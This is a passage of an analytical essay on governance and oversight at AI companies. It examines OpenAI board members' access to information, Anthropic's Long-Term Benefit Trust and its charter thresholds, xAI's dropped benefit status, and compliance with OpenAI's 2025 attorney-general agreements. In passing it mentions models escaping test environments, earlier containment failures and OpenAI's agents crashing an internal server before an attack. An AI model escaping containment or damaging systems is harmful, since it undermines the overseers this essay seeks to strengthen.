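The summary omits whether Altman had misled the directors, which is the question most relevant to the board's authority. WilmerHale confirmed that the board had stated its reasons accurately, but not that those reasons were true. The finding about product safety is also narrower than it looks, because a board can lose trust in what it hears about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. Toner's account fits this description.

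OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the full report. In *The Economist* that May, Toner and McCauley objected that the company had given few specifics to justify the conclusion and had kept the report from employees, the press and the public. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that the firm had not shared what really happened. Companies often keep such reports private because publication can waive legal privilege and expose witnesses who spoke in confidence. OpenAI could publish a list of the allegations with WilmerHale's finding on each, which would meet much of the demand without naming anyone. The two members of the committee that received the findings had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, which gives outsiders another reason to want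 more than the committee's summary.

### A director's right to inspect records

The directors already had a legal right to information. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Section 220(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets any director examine a corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which can decide quickly. The company must then prove that the director's purpose is improper, whereas a stockholder who sues for records must generally prove that their purpose is proper.

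A director who suspected that Microsoft had skipped the safety review could therefore have demanded the panel's approvals, but would first have needed a reason to suspect it. The right covers only existing records. It doesn't oblige anyone to explain them, let a director question an engineer, or warn the board about next month's launch. The statute also refers to the corporation's own records. OpenAI's directors sat on the nonprofit's board while most of the work took place in a subsidiary, so a reluctant management could have argued that the right didn't extend to the subsidiary's records.

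Directors can normally also see what the company's lawyers tell the board, but in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) the Court of Chancery described three exceptions. The company can withhold privileged advice if the director agreed to this in advance, if the board has openly formed a committee with its own lawyers, or if the director and the company have plainly become adversaries. Executives who sit on the board have the same inspection right as other directors, and Altman was a director until his removal. Sutskever testified that he kept the memo from the full board because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

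A director who wins access to company records still owes the company confidentiality and generally cannot publish what is in them. Directors also lose the right to inspect records when they leave the board. Members of a governance body who are not directors, such as the trustees of a trust, never have this right.

### What an information-rights clause would contain

Campaigners could ask companies to adopt a clause that fills these gaps and to publish its text. The charter would be the best place for it because any amendment would be public, whereas a clause in a private contract would be easier to weaken unnoticed.

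The clause would first let members of the governance body meet any safety researcher without a manager present, and it would bar the company from punishing the researcher for what they said. At OpenAI, the directors learned what had happened in India only because an employee happened to stop one of them in a hallway. The company could publish how many private meetings took place each year and which teams attended. Journalists and campaigners could then ask current and former staff whether the meetings happened, if the company's confidentiality agreements allowed them to answer.

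The body would also need lawyers and technical experts of its own choosing, with a budget that management could not cut. The evidence at trial left open whether OpenAI's directors had sought any legal advice on the 2023 dismissal, according to AIChief's *Still watching Tasha McCauley’s deposition*, which summarized reporting by The Verge. Outsiders can partly check whether a US charity has independent advisers, because its annual tax return shows its legal fees and names its five highest-paid contractors above $100,000. If the only law firm on the return also represents the business, the body probably lacks independent advice. At other companies, outsiders would need the names of the advisers and the amount spent. The budget matters because access to documents is of little use to part-time directors who have nobody to read them. Not For Private Gain suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit may have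 this weakness.

A right to advance notice would have made the most difference with ChatGPT. A company might have to notify its governance body 30 days before it starts a large training run and 14 days before it releases a model, and include the safety results in the second notice. The definition of a release has to include limited tests and releases by partners, or the rule would not have covered the test in India. Companies usually publish a document describing a new model's safety tests. If they included the date of the release notice, anyone could check whether the body received it at least 14 days before the launch.

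The clause would set a deadline, such as 72 hours, for reporting incidents to the governance body, and list the events that trigger it: a skipped review, a security breach, or a model getting out of its test environment. When an incident became public, the company would disclose the dates on which it found out and told the governance body. Those dates would have shown whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee knew about earlier containment failures before the Hugging Face attack. This check works only for incidents that become public. To find the others, an outside auditor would have to sample the company's internal incident records and look for matching reports to the governance body.

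Staff complaints should reach the governance body without passing through the executives they may concern. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors alongside the WilmerHale findings, but did not say in the announcement who would read the reports. A company could publish each year how many safety complaints staff made, how many reached the governance body and how long the body took to respond. Zero complaints would be hard to interpret, since staff may have nothing to report or may not trust the channel. An anonymous staff survey by an outside firm could help show which is true.

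All five rights depend on executives complying with them. The clause could require the chief executive to certify every quarter that the governance body has received everything it was due, and make a false certificate grounds for dismissal. A board in the position of OpenAI's in 2023 could then point to a signed document, which would be easier to explain to employees and investors than a general loss of trust.

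Companies have reasonable objections to board information rights. Directors can leak, and some have competing interests. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sells a chatbot service called Poe that overlaps with OpenAI's products. Executives may also write less down if they know that every message may reach the board. Confidentiality duties and conflict-of-interest rules can deal with leaks and competing interests reasonably well, but it is harder to prevent executives from writing less down. Neither problem is a strong reason to keep the information rights clause itself secret, because its text and a few dates reveal almost nothing about a model.

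### The open letter of August 2025

The largest public demand for information about OpenAI's governance came while the company was negotiating its restructuring. On August 4, 2025, more than 100 people and groups published an open letter to the company. The organizers were Not For Private Gain, the watchdog group The Midas Project, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 mostly Californian nonprofits, philanthropies and labor groups. The signatories complained that OpenAI was "making a deal on humanity's behalf without allowing us to see the contract", as Al-Sibai, in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*, reported. They asked seven questions, which Encode (2025), an advocacy group involved in the campaign, summarized by subject:

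1. Would OpenAI keep its legal duty to put its charitable mission first?
2. Would the nonprofit lose its power over the business?
3. Did the nonprofit's directors have financial conflicts of interest?
4. What would happen to the caps on investors' profits?
5. Would OpenAI commercialize artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work?
6. Would it stand by the statement of principles that it calls its charter?
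7. What was in the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its subsidiary?

The signatories included Toner, the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and nine former members of OpenAI's team.

OpenAI had not publicly replied to the letter when a forum post about it, *OpenAI sparks trust crisis*, appeared. The restructuring that October provided some answers. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit kept control of the business, and ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. OpenAI had negotiated those terms with two attorneys general, and the letter's signatories read them once they were final.

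None of the letter's seven questions was about what information the nonprofit's directors would receive. The signatories concentrated on legal duties, money and contracts, which the restructuring put at risk. But OpenAI's directors had held nearly all the formal power that the letter's organizers wanted to protect, and by Toner's account they had still learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

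## Outsiders' attempts to read Anthropic's trust, 2023 to October 2026

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. It published a description of the trust but not the trust agreement. For the next three years, outsiders tried to work out the trust's power from the company's announcements, charters they bought from the state of Delaware, and changes in who served as trustees and directors. They learned a good deal about how the trust elects directors but much less about how stockholders could override it.

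### What Anthropic and its lawyers announced

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents. According to Anthropic's announcement, the committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. Anthropic amended its charter to create the trust's Class T stock when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. The trust would elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money, and would elect a majority within four years in any event. Investors in Series C and later rounds got one board seat of their own.

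Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a think tank; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, two global health organizations; Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee; and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US. Trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company called the trust an experiment. It expected the trustees to intervene in long-range matters, such as whether executives had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, but not in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

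In October 2023, three lawyers who had helped design the trust added details in their post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. The trustees would receive advance notice of certain major actions and, under a separate contract, could request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. This right is broader than their limited right to inspect records as holders of Class T stock. Anthropic could refuse a request in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. The trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees, but made the final choice themselves.

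The lawyers described three ways to make major changes to the trust or its rights:

- the trustees and the stockholders could agree on them;
- the trustees and the directors could agree on them, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board;
- a supermajority of stockholders could make them without the trustees.

The required supermajority would grow over time, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave a number. At a threshold of 60%, a few large investors could override the trust, while a threshold of 95% would make it very hard to override. The lawyers also wrote that the company could "enforce" the trust, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, but they did not explain what enforcement would involve.

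### The argument that the trust might be powerless

In May 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that these gaps could hide a trust with no real independence. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed out that stockholders could rewrite the trust if they reached an undisclosed threshold. Amazon and Google had invested heavily, so a few profit-seeking companies might reach it easily. Even without a vote, trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked.

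Stein-Perlman also took the secrecy as evidence that the percentages were embarrassingly weak, since he could hardly imagine how publishing them would otherwise hurt Anthropic much. He asked the company to publish the agreement, explain how the trust's powers could change, promise to announce any changes, and say who sat on the trust and the board. Failing that, he suggested that an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion. He did not argue that the trust should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that other groups might need some power over it.

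One commenter objected that limited power is not the same as no power. This commenter would call the trust powerless only if investors could trivially stop it from overriding their financial interests, for example by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another thought readers should put the chance that the trust was powerless above 10%. They disagreed partly about what "powerless" means, since the second commenter thought OpenAI's directors had been "effectively powerless" to remove Altman despite their legal right to do so.

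Another commenter suggested that Anthropic might be hiding strong terms. After OpenAI's crisis, investors could have worried more about a trust that might upend the company than about one that did nothing. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, was assuring investors that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. A company that wants the public to see its trust as strong and investors to see it as harmless has a reason to keep the terms vague, whether they are strong or weak. But large investors had probably seen the terms before investing, as the commenter acknowledged, so hiding them from the public would have done little to calm those investors. The secrecy was therefore some evidence of weak terms, though less than Stein-Perlman thought.

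The enforcement clause had an innocent explanation. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who misbehave. Anthropic's trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so somebody else must hold that right. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of his next article, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman reported that an independent person had told him the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He remained somewhat suspicious. Even a normal clause could restrain the trustees, because they have a duty to make sure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission. Stockholders could claim in court that trustees who sacrificed a very profitable product had failed in that duty.

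Anthropic's replies came mostly from individual employees. One, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, told Stein-Perlman that he expected the company to publish more about its governance. Israel told *Time* magazine that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they could not help form a supermajority. This answered the worry about those two companies but left open who did hold the votes. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's first article complained that staff had repeatedly declined to clarify the company's commitments and had instead pointed to official publications that did not contain the answer.

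In a 2025 forum discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that the trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, and that the company consulted them about changes to its safety policy. If so, the trust was much better informed than OpenAI's board had been in 2023. One critic accepted that the trust had strong formal powers but doubted that it used them much. The critic suggested that the trust hire its own staff, including a safety researcher whom Anthropic could not dismiss, that some trustees work full time, and that Dario Amodei state publicly that he would not maneuver against the board if it tried to remove him. None of these steps required publishing the trust agreement, and outsiders could have checked most of them by looking for the names of the staff and for Amodei's statement.

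### What readers found in the charters

In June 2024, Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter and its earlier versions from Delaware. He quoted the clause with the missing numbers in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders had to satisfy one of two tests to change the parts of the charter that protect the trust, and both tests became stricter one year after the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

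| Test | Before that date | From that date |
|---|---|---|
| Separate approval by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of Series A preferred stock, and of other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of other voting preferred stock |
| Approval by all voting stock together | At least 75% | At least 85% |

The often-cited 75% and 85% thresholds for overriding the trust are therefore correct for the second test, but stockholders could also use the first. The second test excludes non-voting shares and the trust's own Class T votes. Under either test, at least 75% of the board also had to approve the amendment.

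With five directors, 75% meant four, so any two directors could block an amendment. The trust was due to gain the right to elect two in July 2024, which gave it considerable protection even before it could elect a majority. The founders could also protect it, by withholding their approval under the first test, or by voting against the amendment under the second if they held more than 15% of the votes once the stricter rules applied. But the trust is supposed to be able to check the founders, so it would be in a weak position if it depended on them for protection from other investors.

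Even the date of the change was hard to establish. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted the charter's definition of the date on which the trust would gain its majority, which was May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Stein-Perlman gave the date as November 2024, which would bring in the stricter tests in November 2025. Someone with only the charter could not have worked this out, because the company did not have to file the board's determination with the state.

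He also tried to work out who held enough stock to meet the tests, but gave up because some Series C shares carried votes and others did not, and he couldn't tell which investors had which kind. He still came to think the thresholds were probably reasonable.

Stein-Perlman found no major problem in the charter, which he considered slightly good news. But he lacked the legal training to find a well-hidden loophole, and he could not reconcile two of the clauses. One set out the conditions for amending the trust's protections, while the other seemed to prevent Anthropic from taking away the trust's power while the trust held its stock. He concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the trust agreement.

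The charter also required Anthropic to tell the trust five calendar days before it sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of the voting power. That gave part-time trustees little time to find a lawyer and decide what to do. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, but said he did not know how much this would burden the company.

He shared every version he had obtained, so other people could compare them. The programmer Simon Willison compared how they stated Anthropic's official purpose and found that the 2021 charter committed the company to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while every later version up to 2024 replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). The new wording is no easier to enforce, but the comparison shows that a company can rewrite its stated purpose without many people noticing.

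Another reader paid Delaware $60 for the March 2025 charter and posted it several months later. A new clause could require certain board decisions to have the approval of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of all directors. A trust-elected majority of three out of five directors, or 60%, could not make those decisions if the other two disagreed. The decisions were listed in the Investors' Rights Agreement, which was not public, so the reader could not tell whether they included dismissing the chief executive. This clause weakened the trust's claim to control the board more than anything else readers found in the charters.

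### Working out the trust's powers in October 2026

Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026 as it prepared to go public. The amended charter no longer contained the 61% clause, according to the analysis published by loops on October 7. The investors' director kept some influence over new issues of stock and probably had other powers under the Investors' Rights Agreement.

Anthropic did not say who had elected Chris Liddell when he joined the board, but the analysis shows that a careful reader could infer this without the trust agreement. The charter gave two of the seven seats to common stockholders, one to preferred stockholders and four to the trust. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the common stockholders' seats, and Yasmin Razavi held the preferred stockholders' seat. Liddell therefore had to be in one of the trust's seats, along with Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan. The trust's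 fourth seat was vacant. The inference is sound about who had the legal right to elect Liddell, but it doesn't show whether the trustees found him themselves or accepted a name from management.

The vacancy left six directors, so the trust's three appointees could no longer outvote the other three, and another clause in the charter gave the chief executive, Amodei, an extra vote to break ties. He would lose that vote on matters where he had a conflict of interest, presumably including his own dismissal. On other matters, management could win a vote that it might have lost if the trust had filled its seat.

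Anthropic had said in 2023 that enough stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the charter. The closest provision was a procedure for converting Class T stock into ordinary common stock, but this needed the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement.

This conclusion is less certain than the one about Liddell. The company's lawyers had written in 2023 that the charter, the trust agreement and the other main contracts all used the same amendment process. Anthropic may have changed the charter since then, or someone may have misread a document that had already puzzled Stein-Perlman. The override could also have been in the unpublished voting agreement, which the trust appeared to have signed, since the charter mentioned the trust's "entry into the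 Voting Agreement".

Journalists had no better access. In June, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of Anthropic's investors held what the magazine called a "kill switch". On October 22, a *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust's terms were still undisclosed and described the trust as able to block important decisions. The announcements and charter readings had established only that the trust received notice of certain actions and could then try to stop them through the directors it elected.

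By then, Anthropic had been presenting itself to potential investors. It filed its registration statement on October 26, and the trust agreement became public that month. The SEC's rules on exhibits probably explain the timing better than the campaign does.

### Vacant seats as evidence

Anyone could follow the trust's appointments without seeing any legal documents. In 2023 the news site Vox reported that the trust would elect a director that fall. By late May 2024, Stein-Perlman could not tell whether it had. Within days of his article, Anthropic announced that the trust had elected Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. If Stein-Perlman's dates are right, the trust could elect three of the five directors from November 2024, but about a year later the board had only two directors elected by the trust, Kreps and Hastings. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced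 him by early October.

The trust was also slow to replace its members. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, reducing the trust from five trustees to three. The remaining trustees did not add another until June 2025, when they chose Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. The astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). One seat was still empty, and only Shah remained from the original five.

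The Anthropic employee who defended the trust in 2025 said that it had no deadline for electing directors and was right to spend a few months finding a suitable person. Another participant noted that a board may keep a list of people it could appoint in an emergency while it waits for a better candidate to sell shares in a competitor. These are good explanations for a gap of a few months, but they are less convincing for a trust that had only three members for more than a year, or that left a board seat empty when the vacancy deprived its appointees of their majority.

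Busy trustees could have caused the slow appointments, so the delays do not prove that management controlled the trust. Anthropic could have made the delays easier to interpret by publishing when each seat became vacant, when the search began and who first suggested the person appointed. An appointment that management had opposed would have been much stronger evidence of independence than a full set of trustees.

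The latest vacancy arose in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But trustees who can move straight into senior management may have a financial interest in staying on good terms with it, even if they own no stock. A published waiting period between the two roles would reduce this problem, and outsiders could easily check whether the company kept to it.

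### The change in xAI's legal status

Elon Musk's company xAI had registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC, but gave up that status without announcing it. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the change, and in August 2025 CNBC reported, citing Nevada records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. The records established xAI's legal form, but the change was reported about fifteen months after it occurred.

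In the meantime, professional researchers of AI companies had relied on xAI's old status. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, still treated xAI as a benefit corporation in July 2025. The institute's *Company Structure Mandate* (2025) quoted xAI's registered purpose, to advance scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe. It also noted an advantage of Nevada law that by then no longer applied to xAI, which is that the state's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that strays from its mission.

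The mistake could last so long without anyone hiding anything, because a private company does not have to announce such a change to the public, and people who believe they know its legal status have little reason to pay for a new copy of the records. Campaigners could avoid most of the delay by checking each company's state filings every month and posting any changes. A year of monthly copies would cost roughly $700 for each company, assuming each copy cost about as much as the March 2025 charter. Monthly checks would have revealed Anthropic's 61% clause soon after it appeared, but not any change to the trust agreement, which Anthropic did not have to file with Delaware.

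## The conditions OpenAI accepted in October 2025 and what can be checked

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have become a charity for health care, education and science, with no more power over the business than any minority shareholder. In October 2025, OpenAI instead accepted conditions that let the nonprofit appoint the directors of the business and block its decisions on safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated those conditions, which are public.

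### How the states obtained written terms

The two states had leverage because attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so either state could have challenged the restructuring in court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In May 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, later acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussion with the states, according to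 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

The restructuring agreements are a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated October 27, 2025, and a statement of no objection that Delaware issued the next day. Their main terms are nearly the same. California agreed not to oppose the restructuring, provided that OpenAI's description of its new structure was accurate. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and it ends only if both sides agree in writing.

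This makes the conditions much firmer than a web page about governance, which a company can rewrite at any time. But the memorandum applies only to the state and OpenAI, so employees and campaigners probably cannot enforce it.

### The nonprofit's powers under the agreements

The nonprofit has the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors of the business, through special shares called Class N. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not call this power "sole" because two-thirds of the shareholders can remove them too.

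The shareholders' power to remove directors is a small threat for now. If each share carries one vote, the nonprofit's original 26% stake meant that removing a director it supported would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that new shares sold in March 2026 could have cut the stake to 22.3%, which would lower the threshold to about 86%. A more serious weakness is that the nonprofit has control only while it holds the Class N shares, which its board may choose to give up. That board largely overlaps with the board of the business.

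On safety and security issues, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule is in the company's charter, so outsiders can confirm that it exists. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the rule does not clearly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

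The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the business to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Managers therefore cannot overcome the committee's objection just by showing that a model passed its tests. The committee's chair must not be a director of the business but may observe its board meetings.

The business must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, services and access to research and models that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This is one of the strongest terms in the memorandum. If the committee lacks staff, it is harder to blame management alone, because the nonprofit's directors could insist on having them.

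To reduce the overlap between the boards, the agreements required that within a year a second director, besides the SSC's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Under the remaining terms on authority, the business needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action, including changing its mission, selling material assets and creating most new kinds of stock that can vote for directors. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the business's mission or a material cut in the rights of its Class N shares. It must also tell the state in advance of any material change to the SSC's authority. None of these notices has to be public, so outsiders might never learn that the SSC had lost some of its powers.

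### What OpenAI has not published

Several conditions depend on documents or decisions that were still private when Not For Private Gain reviewed them in September 2026.

| Unpublished item | What it would tell outsiders |
|---|---|
| The contract giving the SSC its approval right | Which actions need approval, and what happens if managers act without it |
| OpenAI's interpretation of "safety and security" | Whether the special rules cover matters such as military contracts |
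| The nonprofit board's written consent of September 15, 2024 | The full scope of the SSC's authority |
| The support and services agreement | What staff and access the nonprofit can demand, and how |
| Membership of the audit, pay and nominating committees of the business | Whether these committees exist and only independent directors sit on them |

The published text's definition of the committee's scope is circular. The mission-only rule covers safety and security issues, including everything the SSC decides, and the SSC's approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security". A reader needs the private consent for more detail. The memorandum also requires the approval right to be consistent with practice before the restructuring, but only insiders know what that practice was.

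OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server on July 4, 2026, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later, before the Hugging Face attack. The SSC oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", so its remit should cover the tests. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval to resume them or the committee merely had the right to intervene if it heard about the problem.

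OpenAI promised to promptly give California the approval contract and any material amendments, so the state should already have a copy. Publishing the clauses on who must approve what would reveal very little about any model, and OpenAI could black out any parts that revealed more. Campaigners could also request the state's copy under California's public records law, though the state may be able to refuse.

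The nonprofit also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the value of the business grows at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would receive. The coalition worried in 2025 that the warrant could bias the SSC towards faster releases. Knowing the number of shares would help outsiders judge how strong that incentive is.

### The compliance review of September 2026

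Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the conditions. It found evidence of compliance with five, presumed compliance with eight and identified three possible breaches. The other four fell in between or were not yet due.

| Verdict | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant (5) | Headquarters in California; nonprofit control through Class N shares; unchanged mission; publication of OpenAI's statement of principles; SSC's power to halt releases | OpenAI's location, share structure and website; no announced change to the mission; sworn testimony about the SSC |
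| Presumed compliant (8) | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets in California; approval of major changes; SSC's status and approval right; its chair's observation rights; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; annual training for directors on both boards | Mostly the absence of any public sign of a breach |
| Potentially noncompliant (3) | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors | Safety incidents; no visible oversight staff; directors' business ties |
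| Partially compliant (1) | Reducing risks to teenagers and others | New protections, but also lawsuits and criticism from experts |
| Uncertain (1) | Governance policies and three independent committees | No public confirmation that the committees exist |
| To be determined (2) | A second nonprofit-only director; an annual public report | Neither had appeared, but the deadlines had not passed |

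The five confirmed items are little help in judging whether the nonprofit controls the business in practice. One is about the location of offices. Another requires OpenAI to publish its principles, which include a promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that gets close to artificial general intelligence first. Anyone can check that the promise is still online, but not whether OpenAI has made any plans to keep it.

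Only the verdict on the SSC's power to halt releases rested on an example of the committee using its authority, which came from testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, about two delays. That testimony is public because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, not because OpenAI chose to report the delays.

The "presumed" verdicts vary in strength. The coalition found no amendments to the business's charter since the restructuring, which is good evidence because any amendment would be public. Nobody outside would notice if Kolter had been shut out of a board meeting or if directors had skipped their training. The coalition acknowledged that it would not expect public confirmation of the training.

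The coalition's doubts about the mission-only rule are reasonable but hard to prove. It was concerned that the Hugging Face attack and other incidents suggested OpenAI was not giving safety enough priority. But directors who considered only the mission could still make a bad decision or be unaware of a problem, so outsiders would need to see the reasons that directors recorded at the time. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had urged the attorneys general to require such records from the SSC for important decisions, including model releases.

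The evidence on resources is stronger. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, made its first full-time hires in March 2026. It announced a chief financial officer and a director of operations, and said it was looking for an executive director. The coalition found nobody whose job was to help oversee the business. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

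The SSC may get help from employees of the business, which the support agreement appears to allow. Those employees could know the models well, but they would be checking the work of the company that decides their pay and promotion. OpenAI could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing how many people work for the committee and who employs them.

OpenAI has probably complied with the literal terms of the condition on independent directors. Sam Altman was the only manager on the board, and the agreements let the business's board decide whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgment. But by the coalition's count, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots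 with OpenAI's models.

The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether either man took part in the decision. OpenAI could publish directors' recusals, along with the disclosures about independence that listed companies must make.

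### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, days after the review, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano had joined its board and the SSC. Until 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He then founded an alignment nonprofit and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He kept a government advisory role but was to recuse himself in that role from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

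The appointment came seven weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. The *Report Card* accepted that it met the requirement, but only just. The wording is open to some argument because California's memorandum called for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, this could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the business's board. Delaware's summary requires only two directors who are not on the business's board, and OpenAI now has two. The practical difference is small, since adding Christiano left nine of eleven directors on both boards, and moving an existing director would have left eight of ten.

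OpenAI went further than the agreements required by making Christiano a non-voting observer on the board of the business, a right the memorandum guarantees only to the SSC's chair. He also seems unlikely to approve whatever management wants, since he wrote on joining that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment therefore makes the committee more credible, but it does not show outsiders what the committee can approve or what staff it has.

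The SSC also depends on employees being willing to raise problems. In October, Korbak and the two other safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed told the SSC that communications around their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to disclose how the SSC responds to such a warning.

### Private meetings with attorneys general

OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit is in charge. In its May 2025 letter to California, OpenAI accused its critics of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus, and when the Foundation appointed Christiano, it credited the states with helping to strengthen its governance. In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). His claim was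 too sweeping, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, and Kolter has since testified about the two delays. But OpenAI has volunteered little of the evidence needed to answer him.

A defender of OpenAI could argue that the public does not need more information because the attorneys general can ask for it. Besides the quarterly meetings with senior executives, members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to California's attorney general twice a year. In these meetings, OpenAI can discuss security weaknesses that would be dangerous to publish, and the officials who hear about them can sue.

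But the memorandum gives the state less access than this argument implies. It does not entitle the attorney general to meet the SSC or read its records. OpenAI works with the attorney general's office to set each agenda. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. The state would have to find another way to pay for technical advice on a dangerous model.

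California also has an economic interest in OpenAI. The memorandum's introduction mentions jobs and tax revenue, and Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he won. There is no evidence that he accepted weaker safety terms in return. But his office negotiated both the safety terms and the commitment to stay, so the public has good reason to want to see how it enforces them.

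In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI's structure and its adherence to the memorandum provided independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project. That August, after the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

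California's experience is the best evidence against relying on private access. On November 16, 2026, the state sued both the Foundation and the business over the attack (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's investigation, refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

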